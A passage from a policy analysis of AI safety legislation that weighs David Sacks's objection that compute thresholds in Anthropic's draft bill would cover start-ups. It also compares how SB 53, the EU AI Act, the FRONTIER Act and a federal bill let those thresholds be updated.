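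David Sacks, the venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, objected that the bill treated models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)).

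Sacks is right that 10^25 no longer marks the frontier. On the earlier assumptions, a run of that size costs about $12.5 million, which many start-ups can afford, and it will get cheaper. A law that used only this threshold would cover a large and growing number of companies.

The criticism is much weaker if the draft bill also has the company tests in Anthropic's framework, because a start-up that spends $50 million a year is far below both of them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals, and the law firm Baker Botts says in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that it "materializes" them. Both descriptions suggest that the bill keeps the company tests, though Baker Botts attributes the tests only to the framework. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* concluded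 that the framework's thresholds would cover only a few developers.

Even with those tests, Sacks's point is reasonable because he said "eventually". As AI becomes part of ordinary software, a growing number of established companies will earn $500 million a year from it. If one of them fine-tunes a large open model, and the law counts the model's original training, the company could be covered without doing any frontier research. Most of these companies would not be start-ups, but they might still be poor targets for a law about catastrophic risk. Requiring a minimum amount of training by the company itself would exclude many of them.

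Anthropic's most detailed public reply did not address this objection. In it, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, answered four other criticisms (thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes the reply at length). One concerned "risk thresholds", meaning the 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage that define a catastrophe, not the amount of compute. In an earlier dispute with Sacks, in October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit "the entire ecosystem" (The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

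Other critics thought the draft was too weak. Ramakrishnan, co-author of the entity-based proposal, called it "astonishingly bad". The objections that thezvi collected are mostly about the loss of state powers and the difficulty of stopping a dangerous model, not about which companies the bill would cover.

### Who can change a threshold?

Any fixed numerical threshold will need updating. In *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, Reason Foundation supports SB 53's limited scope but expects its compute threshold to need repeated updates. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months, half the pace that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for language models. Even at the slower pace, performance that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.5 × 10^25 in two years.

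The procedures for updating differ in who decides and in which direction the number can move:

| Law or bill | Who can change the compute threshold | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology | Up or down | First recommendations due by 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects | Up or down | Three months to object, which either can extend by three more |
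| FRONTIER Act | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Up only | Review at least every two years; changes take effect after 180 days or more |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal's federal bill) | The Secretary of Energy proposes; Congress must approve by joint resolution | Up or down | No change until Congress acts |

California removed the attorney general's power to adjust SB 53's definitions, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and so chose a slow way to update them. If legislators accepted a recommendation made in January 2027 and passed an ordinary bill that autumn, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. Singer and colleagues expect that early decisions about which companies to cover will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

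The Commission can act faster by adopting a delegated act, which changes details of a law without new legislation. However, the 10^25 threshold was still unchanged after the July 2026 amendments.

Raising that figure to 10^26 would spare companies whose training runs cost between about $12.5 million and $125 million on the earlier assumptions. But it would also spare the richest companies. By Epoch AI's estimates, the law would stop presuming systemic risk for 31 of the 33 models on its list, including OpenAI's GPT-4.5. A developer staying just below the threshold could use ten times as much compute as it can now, which would lower the reducible part of the loss by 29% according to the scaling formula.

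Legislators who want to help small firms could instead leave the compute threshold unchanged and exempt companies with low revenue and low spending. A rich laboratory could benefit from this exemption only by moving the work to an exempt partner.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Yet the bill also tells the Under Secretary to set thresholds that cover the developers and models whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower a compute threshold. *Congress moves at tech pace* recommends that the sponsors instead allow the threshold to go down but not up. That would close the gap below the threshold more quickly, but only new legislation could release companies once runs above 10^26 become routine.
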